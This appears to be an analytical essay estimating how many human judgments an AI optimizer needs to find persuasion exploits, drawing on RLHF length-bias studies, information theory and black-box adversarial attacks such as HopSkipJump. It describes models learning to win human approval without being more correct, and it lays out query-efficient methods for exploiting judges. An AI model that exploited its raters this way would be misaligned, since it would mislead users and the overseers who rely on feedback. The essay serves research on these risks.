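# How many human judgments an AI needs to find persuasion exploits

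## What is being counted, and why does the count matter?

Companies that build AI models commonly train them on human approval. People read a model's answers and say which ones they like, and training shifts the model toward answers of that kind. Approval and correctness usually go together. When they don't, training can teach a model to please its readers whether or not it is right, even if nobody intends it. It is not settled how many human judgments this takes. Information theory, optimization theory, research on attacks against machine classifiers and experiments on people are all relevant, but researchers in these fields count different things, so the terms need defining first.

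An *optimizer* is a process that produces messages and changes them in response to verdicts. It is usually the training of an AI model, though software that tests advertising headlines would also qualify. A *judge* is the person who reads a message and gives the verdict. The optimizer receives only the verdict, so the judge is a *black box*, a system whose outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden.

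A *query* is one verdict from one judge on one message or one pair of messages. Ten judges who each compare the same pair make ten queries. The verdict may be a score, a yes or no, or a *preference comparison*, in which the judge only picks the better of two messages and so gives at most one bit of information. *Query complexity* is the smallest number of queries with which any method can reach a stated goal. If researchers reach the goal with 20,000 verdicts, the query complexity is at most 20,000, but 500 might also have been enough.

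### Longer answers

An *exploit* is a way of writing that raises a judge's approval without raising correctness. Length is a harmless example. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 179 people each read a language model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the explanation. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

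People trusted the long explanations more but did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a participant gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase indicating confidence.

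An exploit is *reliable* if it works at a stated rate on judges and topics other than the ones the optimizer used to find it. The definition includes a rate because a specific claim, such as "padding wins 60% of comparisons between equally accurate answers, with new judges and new topics", is easier to test than "people like long answers".

Length is not always an exploit, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough answer with supporting evidence tends to be longer, and that sometimes the user has asked for detail. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones across 14 commonly used preference datasets, but warns against attributing the preference to length alone. The Steyvers experiment is a clean case because the answers, and so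 their accuracy, stayed the same. Persuasion in general is harder to classify. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) questions whether a bright line always separates rational from manipulative persuasion, and gives the selective use of facts as an example. Any count of queries therefore depends on what one agrees to call a success.

Expertise does not remove the problem. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians picked the better of two AI answers to medical questions. For 5,168 of these, they could compare the choice with the same clinician's ratings of both answers. In 39% of these votes the preferred answer was rated no higher for accuracy than the rejected one, and in 46% it was rated no higher for harmlessness. Most of these were ties, and the preferred answer was rated strictly lower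 on accuracy in only 2.1% of votes and on harmlessness in 4.0%. But when two answers tie on accuracy, something else has to decide the vote, which gives an exploit a chance to influence it. The preferred answers again tended to be longer. Elhassan and colleagues add that more votes would not fix this. More votes give a more precise measure of what judges like, including any preference for length.

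### Training on approval as querying

The standard method for training on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe its usual form. Developers start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judge's choice for each pair. From these choices they train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

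$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

so that an answer with a score one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Then the developers train the language model itself to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

Every recorded human choice is a query in the sense above, and only these choices are counted. The last stage needs no more of them, because the reward model replaces the judges and can score as many answers as the developers' computing budget allows. It doesn't matter that the developers wanted helpful answers rather than exploits, because the procedure searches for whatever scores well.

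One of the datasets Singhal and colleagues used held about 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Training on it increased the model's average answer length from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

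The win rates come from language models that simulate human preferences, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have their own length bias, so the results don't show that real judges would be fooled. Also, on a set of technical questions, about half of the gain in reward remained after controlling for length. Still, the optimizer arrived at longer answers using fewer than 20,000 human judgments, though nobody directed it toward length and it could not choose which pairs the judges compared.

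### Four goals

"Finding an exploit" can mean several things, and they do not cost the same.

The count can be the number of judgments needed for *one success on one judge*. This number can be small, since one lucky message is enough, but it can also be large. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a writer for the prediction-market site Manifold describes a month in which he promised to try very hard to settle a bet as "no" while the site's users tried to talk him into "yes". He put his odds of holding out at about 80%, but gave in after hundreds of comments and roughly $4,000 in pledges to charity. The pledges were a large part of why he gave in, so this is a poor example of an exploit, which is a way of writing. But it does show how little one judge reveals about others. As a commenter objected, somebody else might have run the same experiment, held firm, and drawn the opposite lesson.

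To find a message that works on most judges, the optimizer has to spend queries on different people, and a message can do well by luck. One that works on 30% of judges will persuade all of the first three about one time in 37. An optimizer that tries a thousand such messages on three judges each will therefore find about 27 that persuade all three, though none of them works on most people.

The AI may be searching for a policy that works on new topics. In machine learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do, in this case what to write. RLHF produces policies. A message about vaccines is no use in a dispute about tax law, but a habit such as writing at length carries over. Finding such a habit may take more queries than finding one message, because it must work across topics, but the AI then doesn't have to search again for each new topic.

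Finding an exploit and proving that it works are separate jobs. Steyvers and colleagues could guess without any queries that length impresses people, but testing the idea alongside the wording of uncertainty took 7,160 estimates, from 179 people at 40 questions each. By an ordinary sample-size calculation, it takes about 780 independent verdicts to show that a style wins 55% of comparisons rather than 50%, and about 30 if it wins 75% (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). The tester must also know which answers are correct to show that approval rose and correctness did not. An optimizer needs none of this. It can follow evidence too weak to pass a statistical test, so a model may have picked up an exploit well before its developers have the evidence to say so.

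### Queries and computation

Query complexity doesn't count the work an optimizer does between queries, which can be very large even when nothing about the judge is hidden. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (Wojtowicz, 2024), a speaker has a finite list of true facts and may disclose any selection of them. The listener starts with known beliefs and updates them by the rules of probability. The problem is to determine whether any selection would raise the listener's belief in some claim above a given threshold.

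This is hard because facts interact. Suppose there are six equally likely scenarios, and the claim is true in scenarios 1, 2 and 3 and false in 4, 5 and 6. Fact A rules out scenarios 1, 4 and 5. Fact B rules out 2, 4 and 5. Either fact alone raises the listener's belief from one half to two thirds. Together they leave only scenarios 3 and 6, and belief drops back to one half. With 30 facts, there are more than a billion selections to consider.

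Wojtowicz claims that the problem is *NP-complete*, meaning that a proposed selection is quick to check, but the problem is at least as hard as any other whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all such problems quickly. His proof is flawed, however. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, noticed that it relies on a threshold of complete certainty, and that this case is easy. A true fact can only rule scenarios out, so if any selection makes the listener certain, disclosing everything does too, and the speaker only has to check that one selection. Grastien then gives a new proof of hardness for thresholds in general, based on the same tradeoff as the toy example, in which the speaker must rule out the scenarios that count against the claim and as few as possible of those that count for it. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*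 (2020) studies a different model, in which a sender presents evidence to get a receiver to take an action, and finds that even approximating the sender's best strategy can be intractable, again assuming that no method solves all NP-complete problems quickly.

The conclusion still holds and has better support than it first did, but it is narrower than it sounds. It assumes a listener who reasons perfectly and whose beliefs the speaker knows exactly. It covers the choice of facts but not style, so it has no bearing on length. It also concerns the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that some cases are easy, for instance when each fact is a separate measurement and the speaker can report only the favourable ones.

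The number of queries needed to find an exploit can be unrelated to the amount of computation needed. Wojtowicz's speaker already knows the listener, so he needs no queries, but he may face an intractable computation. An optimizer choosing between two greetings for a stranger has nothing to compute but still has to ask which one the stranger prefers. An exploit that takes few queries may therefore still be hard to find, and hard computation does not protect judges whose weaknesses are simple.

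### Is human feedback on persuasion cheap?

People who worry about AI persuasion disagree about whether human judgments of persuasion attempts are easy to collect. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) argued that they are. She thought persuasion suits machine learning because each attempt takes minutes and its result is available at once, whereas a system learning to carry out months-long plans must wait months for its results. Advertisers already compare versions of their messages on live audiences. A developer could also pay people to chat with a model and then report their opinions. At $20 an hour and ten minutes a chat, $100 million buys 30 million chats. Barnes thought a model could learn to persuade even without such a project, because a company that trains on customer feedback will tend to get a system that tells customers what they want to hear.

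One of her doubts was that people may not really believe what they say they believe just after a conversation, or act on it a week later, and data on lasting change is harder to get. Another was that evolution should have left people with some resistance to manipulation by strangers. She considered a demanding standard: half of the people warned that an AI might lie to them would still come away trusting it above their other sources. She gave a 15% chance that somebody could build such an AI with about $100 million of effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called her numbers "very made-up".

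The opposing argument is that even very advanced AI systems may remain socially clumsy because they lack good practice with people. Current models read enormous amounts of text and train against reward models, but they get almost no practice at dealing with anyone directly. Text can teach a model to predict what a person will do, but it does not obviously teach the model how to change what that person does. Practice would require either a great many paid people or a cheaper substitute, such as other AI models in the role of the audience. On this view, good data from people would be extremely expensive, and the substitutes are poor. The argument includes two caveats, that general intelligence might bring social skill without practice and that a system might persuade simply by knowing more.

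Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people in which AI systems persuaded more effectively than expert humans, even when the experts had prepared and practised and could win £1,000 bonuses. This is some evidence against forecasts that AI persuasion will stay clumsy, at least in text. It is much weaker evidence about how many human judgments an AI needs to find an exploit, because a system can change minds with accurate information without exploiting anyone, and because a win over human experts does not show how much human feedback the winning system received.

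A developer also might not have to hire anyone. A commenter on the Manifold story argued that a large company could train on its real users, with sales as the signal, while simulated users would have quirks that do not carry over to people. If that is right, the supply of verdicts depends less on wages than on which companies already have an audience. Barnes's 30 million chats are also a supply, but whether they are enough depends on how many verdicts a reliable exploit takes, which neither side has estimated. $100 million buys enough verdicts for three thousand exploits if each takes ten thousand, but far too few for even one if each takes ten billion.

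## How much information does one human preference carry?

Information theory gives a lower limit on the number of human verdicts an optimizer needs to find a reliable exploit. The optimizer starts out not knowing which way of writing works, and each verdict can give it only a limited amount of information. The limit, which holds for any search method, is the total information it needs divided by the most that one verdict can provide. This limit is easy to calculate but often far below the number of verdicts a search actually needs.

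### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the thing in question has $M$ possible values with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, its entropy is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

When all $M$ values are equally likely, the entropy is $\log_2 M$ bits. Eight equally likely strategies have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to get from eight to one. If a writer has 20 two-way choices of style, such as long or short and formal or casual, there are $2^{20}$ combinations, or about a million. If exactly one of them works and the optimizer has no idea which, its uncertainty is 20 bits.

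*Mutual information* is the amount by which an answer reduces the uncertainty on average. If $V$ is the strategy that works and $Y$ is the verdict, then

$$I(V;Y) = H(V) - H(V \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid V)$$

Here $H(V \mid Y)$ is the average entropy that remains after the optimizer receives the verdict. The expression on the right gives the same number as the unpredictability of the verdict minus the unpredictability that would remain for somebody who already knew which strategy works.

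This second route shows why a two-way verdict carries at most one bit. Two outcomes have at most one bit of entropy, and only when they are equally likely beforehand. If the judge never errs, a query that splits the eight strategies into four and four carries a full bit. Separating one strategy from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits, because seven times out of eight it rules out just one candidate. If the optimizer can already predict the answer, the query carries no information. Researchers disagree about how many bits a model gains from a whole training episode, but they don't dispute the one-bit limit on a single two-way verdict.

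### Noisy verdicts

Judges disagree with each other and with themselves. Suppose that each verdict points the right way with probability $p$, and that errors are independent. Even somebody who knew the working strategy would then be unsure of the verdict, with entropy

$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$$

so a comparison carries at most $1 - H(p)$ bits.

When a query splits the same eight strategies into two groups of four and the judge is right 75% of the time, each strategy in the favoured group has a probability of 3/16 after the verdict, and each of the others has 1/16. The entropy falls from 3 bits to 2.81, so the verdict removes 0.19 bits, while a perfect judge would remove one bit. The table shows the same calculation for other values of the judge's accuracy, $p$, and the number of comparisons needed to collect 20 bits.

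| Verdict points the right way | Most bits per comparison | Fewest comparisons for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 690 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 2,800 |

Near 50%, the information is roughly $2.9\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ bits, so halving the judge's edge over a coin toss quadruples the number of comparisons.

A search can get close to these numbers if the candidates form an ordered list and each query asks whether the target lies above or below some point. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares this to sending a message over a noisy line, where the target's position is the message, each query is one use of the line, and the judge's errors are the noise. For a list of $n$ items, an average of about $\log_2 n / (1 - H(p))$ queries is necessary and sufficient for the chance of a wrong result to approach zero as the list grows.

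In *Noisy searching*, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021) analyse methods that come this close. The basic idea is to keep a weight for every candidate and ask a question that splits the total weight about evenly. After each answer, the method multiplies the weights of the candidates that the answer favours by the probability of a correct answer, and the other weights by the probability of an error. No single answer eliminates a candidate, so later answers can undo a mistake.

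An optimizer could instead repeat each question until the majority is almost certainly right. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a number of repetitions that guarantees this. For 20 questions, with judges who are right 60% of the time and a 5% risk of any mistake, the formula gives about 600 verdicts per question, or 12,000 in all. That is more than the task needs, so an optimizer can waste many verdicts by requiring near-certainty at every step.

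### Settling for a good guess

The table divides one quantity by another, as if the optimizer had to remove all of its uncertainty. In practice it can accept some risk of picking the wrong strategy. *Fano's inequality* takes this into account. As Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it, if $\hat{V}$ is the optimizer's guess among $M$ strategies and $P_e$ is the probability that the guess is wrong, then

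$$H(V \mid \hat{V}) \le H(P_e) + P_e \log_2 (M-1)$$

The left side is the uncertainty that remains once the guess is known. To clear it up, one could first ask whether the guess is right, which involves at most $H(P_e)$ bits. Only if it is wrong, which happens a fraction $P_e$ of the time, does one also have to ask which of the other $M-1$ strategies is the right one. When all the strategies start out equally likely and $n$ verdicts supply at most $1 - H(p)$ bits each, the inequality becomes

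$$n \ge \frac{\log_2 M - H(P_e) - P_e \log_2 (M-1)}{1 - H(p)}$$

With a million strategies and a 5% risk of error, the numerator is 18.7 bits instead of 20. At $p = 0.60$, the optimizer then needs at least 640 comparisons instead of 690. Scarlett and Cevher show that limits of this kind hold even when the searcher chooses each query based on earlier answers.

Greater certainty requires fairly few extra comparisons. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed to search an ordered list. The bound includes a separate term for confidence, because the search has to distinguish the target from its two neighbours. At $p = 0.60$, this term is about 74 comparisons for a 5% risk of error and 170 for a 0.1% risk. Reducing the risk fifty-fold raises the total only from about 730 comparisons to 860.

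Having several acceptable answers helps much more. Scarlett and Cevher also give a version of Fano's inequality for searches that only have to get close enough to the target. If any of $N$ strategies would do, $\log_2 M$ shrinks to roughly $\log_2 (M/N)$. An optimizer can use any exploit that works, so if 1,000 of the million strategies work, it needs about 10 bits instead of 20, and the minimum number of comparisons halves.

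### From quality to probability

The bounds take $p$ as given, but $p$ depends on which messages the judge compares. The usual way to calculate it is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, which reward models use to turn scores into predicted choices. The model uses only the gap $d$ between the two messages' scores, and gives $p = 1/(1 + e^{-d})$. A gap of 0.2 points gives 55%, 0.4 gives 60%, 1.1 gives 75% and 2.2 gives 90%. Going from a gap of 0.2 to 1.1 multiplies the information in a comparison by 26, so strong effects take far fewer comparisons to find than weak ones. An optimizer that writes its own messages can therefore use fewer queries by exaggerating the differences between them. A judge's preference between messages of 34 and 115 words will usually be clearer than between messages of 34 and 40, at least until the longer message becomes tedious.

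Lambert's RLHF lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists reasons to doubt that preferences can be reduced to one score. Preferences drift while people are judging, depend on how the question is framed, and can go in circles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 69% of the time. If they prefer C to A instead, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

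This is a problem for anyone who trains a reward model, but it matters much less for the information limit. The ceiling of $1 - H(p)$ bits depends only on $p$, the probability that a verdict is correct, regardless of where that probability comes from.

### When a query can test only one candidate

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 phrases works, and each query can only ask whether a particular phrase is the one. The judge makes no errors. The optimizer has $\log_2 1000$, or about 10, bits to learn, so the simple limit is 10 queries. But it can predict almost every answer, because 999 times out of 1,000 the answer to its first query will be no. That answer carries

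$$\frac{1}{1000}\log_2 1000 + \frac{999}{1000}\log_2\frac{1000}{999} \approx 0.011 \text{ bits}$$

Trying the phrases one by one takes about 500 queries on average and 999 at worst. If the optimizer instead draws phrases from an endless supply in which one in 1,000 works, the average is 1,000. Either way, the limit of 10 is far too low.

Lecture slides from the University of Liège illustrate the difference with two guessing games. In "Sixty-three", a player looks for a whole number from 0 to 63 by repeatedly asking whether it is in the upper half of the remaining range. Each answer gives one bit, so six questions are enough. In "submarine", the player looks for one square on an eight-by-eight grid by firing at single squares. There are again 64 possibilities and 6 bits to learn, but a miss on the first shot gives only 0.02 bits, and the search takes about 32 shots on average.

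Questions don't have to split the candidates perfectly evenly. Dereniowski and colleagues point out that even splits are usually impossible even in an ordered list, because one candidate may carry much of the weight, and their methods still lose very little. Uneven splits become a problem when every available question is as lopsided as a shot at a single square.

Testing many candidates together can reduce the number of judgments needed. Scarlett and Cevher discuss this method, called *group testing*, which began in medical testing. If exactly one of 1,000 people is infected, a laboratory can test a mixture of samples from 500 of them, keep halving whichever group contains the infected person, and find that person in about ten tests. An optimizer can similarly put several features into one message. If approval rises, at least one of them probably helped. But features can cancel each other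 out or work only in combination, and putting 500 candidate phrases into one answer would ruin it.

Noise makes testing one candidate at a time much more expensive. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, analyse a puzzle of this form. A bag holds an endless supply of coins. A small fraction $\alpha$ of them land heads with probability $\theta_1$ and the rest with a lower probability $\theta_0$. A player can flip any coin as often as she likes and has to find one of the rare ones. For an optimizer, a coin is a style and a flip is a verdict. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of flips grows as

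$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)^2}$$

If one style in 1,000 wins 60% of comparisons and the others win 50%, finding it takes about 100,000 comparisons. Queries that split the candidates evenly could find it with about 340 at the same level of noise. The figure of 100,000 is only an order of magnitude, because it leaves out constants that matter. *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (Chandrasekaran and Karp, 2012) gives an optimal strategy and proves an upper limit on the number of flips it needs. In the version Jamieson and colleagues quote, that limit is about 1.6 million comparisons for this example at 95% certainty.

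A good player drops most coins after a poor start and spends more flips on the promising ones. Jamieson and colleagues show that flipping every coin the same number of times takes more flips in total, by a factor that grows with $\log(1/\alpha)$, even when the player picks the best possible number of flips per coin.

So the count depends heavily on the kind of exploit the optimizer is looking for. Almost any two answers differ in length, so almost any comparison gives some evidence about whether judges like length. An exact phrase that fails when one word changes is more like the submarine. Many exploits probably fall between these two, and for strategies that vary continuously, the count also depends on how many dimensions they can vary in.

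Too little information is unlikely to be what keeps a model from learning broad habits, at least. Singhal and colleagues used a dataset of 19,600 comparisons to train a model, which came to write longer answers. That dataset could carry up to 570 bits if 60% of its verdicts are right, and up to 3,700 bits if 75% are. Many of those bits concern things other than length, but one bit is enough to record whether judges like longer answers.

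### More bits per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a general inverse law. If each query reveals $I$ bits about the thing sought and the searcher accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure, the minimum number of queries is

$$\frac{\log_2 (1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

so twice the information per query means half the queries. They tested the law on seven language models. When each query could depend on earlier answers, the number of queries fell almost exactly in proportion as the estimated information rose. On logarithmic scales the slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03, where the law predicts −1. With less adaptive methods the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26. Extra information seems to help only a searcher that acts on it.

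The proportionality is more convincing than the exact formula. If a judge answers a yes-or-no question without error, one query gives the answer with certainty, but the formula requires 6.6 queries to reduce the risk of failure to 1%. The formula can also overestimate the number of queries when there is noise. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one of two messages, and an optimizer wants to know which one. At a 1% risk, the formula gives about 230 queries. If the optimizer stops when one message leads by 12 votes, it needs about 60 on average and is wrong less than 1% of the time.

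Kaneko and Baldwin summarise the result as a scaling law, which is a weaker claim than an exact minimum. They also use Fano's inequality to derive a version for $K$ possible targets, $\left((1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1\right)/I$, which does not have this fault.

Developers can get more bits per query by asking judges for more than which answer they prefer. Lambert describes several formats in use, including a thumbs up or down, a five-point scale whose middle point means a tie, and an eight-point scale that forces the judge to lean one way. Five outcomes carry at most 2.3 bits and eight carry at most 3, but only if the judge uses every point equally often and makes no errors. A judge who picks one point on the five-point scale 60% of the time and the other four equally often produces 1.8 bits, some of which is noise. Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces the ratings to a chosen and a rejected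 answer before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

A thumbs up can carry more or less information depending on how often judges give it. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) extends the theory to verdicts whose approval rates are not centered on 50%. If judges approve one kind of message 45% of the time and another 55%, a verdict carries at most 0.007 bits about which kind of message they saw. With rates of 85% and 95%, the maximum is 0.021 bits, three times as much for the same ten-point difference, because verdicts vary less when nearly everyone approves.

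A written reason can carry much more information than a comparison. A judge who writes "I liked that it covered every case" gives the optimizer a good idea of where to look. If a comment narrows 1,000 candidate features to 10, it provides 6.6 bits, as much as at least 230 comparisons at $p = 0.60$. It also avoids the submarine problem, because the judge points to a region of the grid and the optimizer doesn't have to fire at each square. This only works if the stated reason is the real one, and a person who unknowingly favours long answers may give a different explanation. Lambert describes such formats as "richer signal, harder collection" and says developers don't use them much.

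### The cost of proof

To work out how many votes it takes to prove that an exploit raises approval, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the standard approximation

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the *preference margin*. The constant 2.63 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. It takes about 260 votes to confirm that a style wins 60% of comparisons instead of 50%, and about 1,050 if it wins 55%. The earlier figure of 780 votes for 55% is lower because it allowed an 80% chance of detection.

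Lee defines the margin as $\delta = p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so a 60–40 split has a margin of 0.10, although many people would call it a 20-point lead. Putting 0.20 into the formula would give 66 votes, a quarter of the right number. Lee's headline figure of at least 500 votes for margins of 0.10 or less is also easy to misread, because it is for the median pair in that group, which had a margin of 0.072. At exactly 0.10, the formula gives 263 votes.

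The data come mainly from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two AI models. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each. Six had margins of 0.10 or less, which is a small group to generalise from. The median margin was 0.32, large enough to confirm with 26 votes. Lee thinks the median is this large partly because of a selection effect, since clear-cut comparisons tend to attract more votes.

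These are best-case numbers. Lee leaves out ties, so if 30% of judgments are ties, 263 decisive votes require about 375 judgments. The formula also assumes that votes are independent. For a 55% win rate, a correlation of 0.0001 between votes raises the requirement from 1,051 votes to 1,174, and with a correlation of 0.001 no practical number of votes is enough. Lee found practically no correlation among votes on the same prompt, but visitors to Chatbot Arena rarely use the same prompt twice, so that check could not have found much. Correlation is a greater danger when a small group of judges casts many votes.

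Lee proves that when a preference is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, focusing on the most revealing ones does not substantially reduce the number of votes a tester needs in the worst case. If the preference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompts, a small first round to find them can save votes overall.

Checking 1,000 candidate styles for exploits would take 263,000 votes, at 263 votes each, and about 25 styles with no effect would still appear to raise approval by chance.

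## How many queries do attacks on machine classifiers need?

Computer security researchers have measured in some detail how many queries it takes to fool an image classifier, because they can run thousands of queries without paying or tiring human judges. They look for *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered, usually so slightly that people hardly notice, so that the classifier gets them wrong. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a photograph that a neural network correctly labels as a tiger cat but labels as a bus after small changes to the pixels.

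In this research the attacker takes the place of the optimizer, and the classifier takes the place of the judge. An attack is *untargeted* if any wrong label will do and *targeted* if the attacker needs a particular one. The query counts are how many queries particular methods needed, so they are upper limits on query complexity and don't rule out a method that needs fewer.

### Scores and labels

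An attacker who can't see a classifier's inner workings may still have one of two kinds of access to its output. With *score access*, the classifier returns its confidence in each category, such as 98% tiger cat and 1% bus. With *label-only access*, it returns only the top category. Label-only access is closer to a human verdict, because a judge who picks one of two messages doesn't report how close the decision was.

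Scores help because they show partial progress. If a change lowers the confidence in "tiger cat" from 98% to 97%, the attacker knows to keep it, even though the label stays the same. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) collects published results for 20 attacks, some of which can be compared directly. In one comparison, untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a standard neural network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, could change each colour value by at most 5% of its range. Square Attack adds random coloured squares and keeps those that move the scores the right way. It fooled the classifier on every image, with an average of 73 queries. RayS, which uses only labels, succeeded on 99.8% of images, with an average of 574. On another network, Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 197 queries and RayS averaged 748.

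Hiding the scores therefore multiplied the number of queries by about eight in one case and four in the other. That is a fairly small increase, since a score with several decimal places could in principle carry far more than one bit.

Most published counts are harder to compare. Mahmood and Rathbun point out that some papers count a success only if the altered image stays within a set distance of the original, while others count any wrong label, however much the image has changed. The second standard is much easier to meet.

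### HopSkipJump step by step

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only method that worked on large image classifiers. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it toward the original photograph in small random steps. It keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. The image thus moves along the *boundary*, where the classifier's label changes, and gets closer to the original.

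This works about as well as attacks with full access to the network, but it takes many more queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries before it stopped improving. DeepFool, which can inspect the network, found a slightly smaller change with 44 passes through it. Brendel and colleagues add that far fewer queries are enough if the attacker only wants a change that people can barely see.

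*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reduced the number of queries by using the answers that the Boundary Attack discards. HopSkipJump also starts from a misclassified image, then repeats three steps.

1. It finds the boundary by binary search. It blends the misclassified image with the original half and half, checks the label, and keeps halving the interval in which the label changes. For an ImageNet photograph this takes about 26 queries.
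2. It estimates which way the boundary faces. It makes $B$ copies of the boundary image, adds a different tiny random change $u_b$ to each, and records $\phi_b = +1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. The average $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \phi_b u_b$ points roughly away from the region of correct labels.
3. It takes a step in that direction, and halves the step until the label is wrong. Then it returns to the binary search, which now ends closer to the original.

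The direction estimate uses most of the queries. It takes 100 in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, so 1,000 queries are enough for only about five rounds.

The table compares the two methods on ResNet classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten categories. Every altered image fools the classifier, so the better method is the one that changes the original less. The numbers show the typical change per colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, converted from the median distances that Chen and colleagues report.

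| Images and goal | Method | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 12.8 | 10.8 | 1.2 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 36 | 27 | 2.7 |
| | HopSkipJump | 11.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 24 | 21 | 1.8 |
| | HopSkipJump | 6.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 58 | 54 | 27 |
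| | HopSkipJump | 47 | 25 | 7.2 |

On ImageNet, an untargeted HopSkipJump attack gets closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack does with 20,000. Whether the attack is targeted matters even more than the method. A targeted HopSkipJump attack needs 20,000 queries to get roughly as close as an untargeted one gets with 1,000.

A preference comparison has only two outcomes, so the untargeted figures fit better when an optimizer only has to make its message win. The targeted figures are more relevant if it must make the judge adopt one specific false belief out of many.

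### Fewer than 1,000 queries

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) tests an attack limited to 1,000 label-only queries per image. On ResNet-50, with the same 5% limit on each colour value, the attack succeeded on 67% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 10% for Sign-OPT, an earlier label-only method.

Successful attacks took 46 queries on average, but each failed attack used all 1,000 allowed. Counting failures, the attack used about 530 queries per success, and nine tenths of all queries went to images where it failed. An attacker who needs to succeed on only some images, no matter which, could avoid most of those queries by giving up on an image early.

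The attack uses *Bayesian optimization*, a search method for cases where each query takes a lot of time or money. The attacker keeps a statistical model that predicts the answer to any possible query and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The attacker then chooses a query for which the predicted result is good or the prediction is very uncertain, and uses the answer to update the model.

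Suya, Tian and colleagues had earlier tried this on spam filters in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017). They represented each email as 55 numbers and searched for a small change that would make a filter accept spam. When they allowed only small changes, Bayesian optimization needed about a tenth as many queries as random search. In one case it needed 16 queries, while random search needed more than 400. That gap may really be wider, because they stopped each random search at 500 queries. However, these experiments were preliminary, and the filters returned confidence scores.

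With labels only, the model has much less to learn from. Every query before the first success returns the same answer, so the model can only steer the search away from the areas around earlier failures, like spacing out shots in the submarine game. If 46 queries are often enough, successful inputs can't be rare in the space searched, and that is because of where Shukla and colleagues chose to search.

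An ImageNet photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. Shukla and colleagues searched over only 972 numbers, which describe the colour changes for an 18-by-18 grid, and applied each cell's change to a whole block of pixels. For another measure of distance, they used smooth waves of colour instead of blocks. In both cases, the attacker searches a small *subspace*, a set of changes that relatively few numbers can describe.

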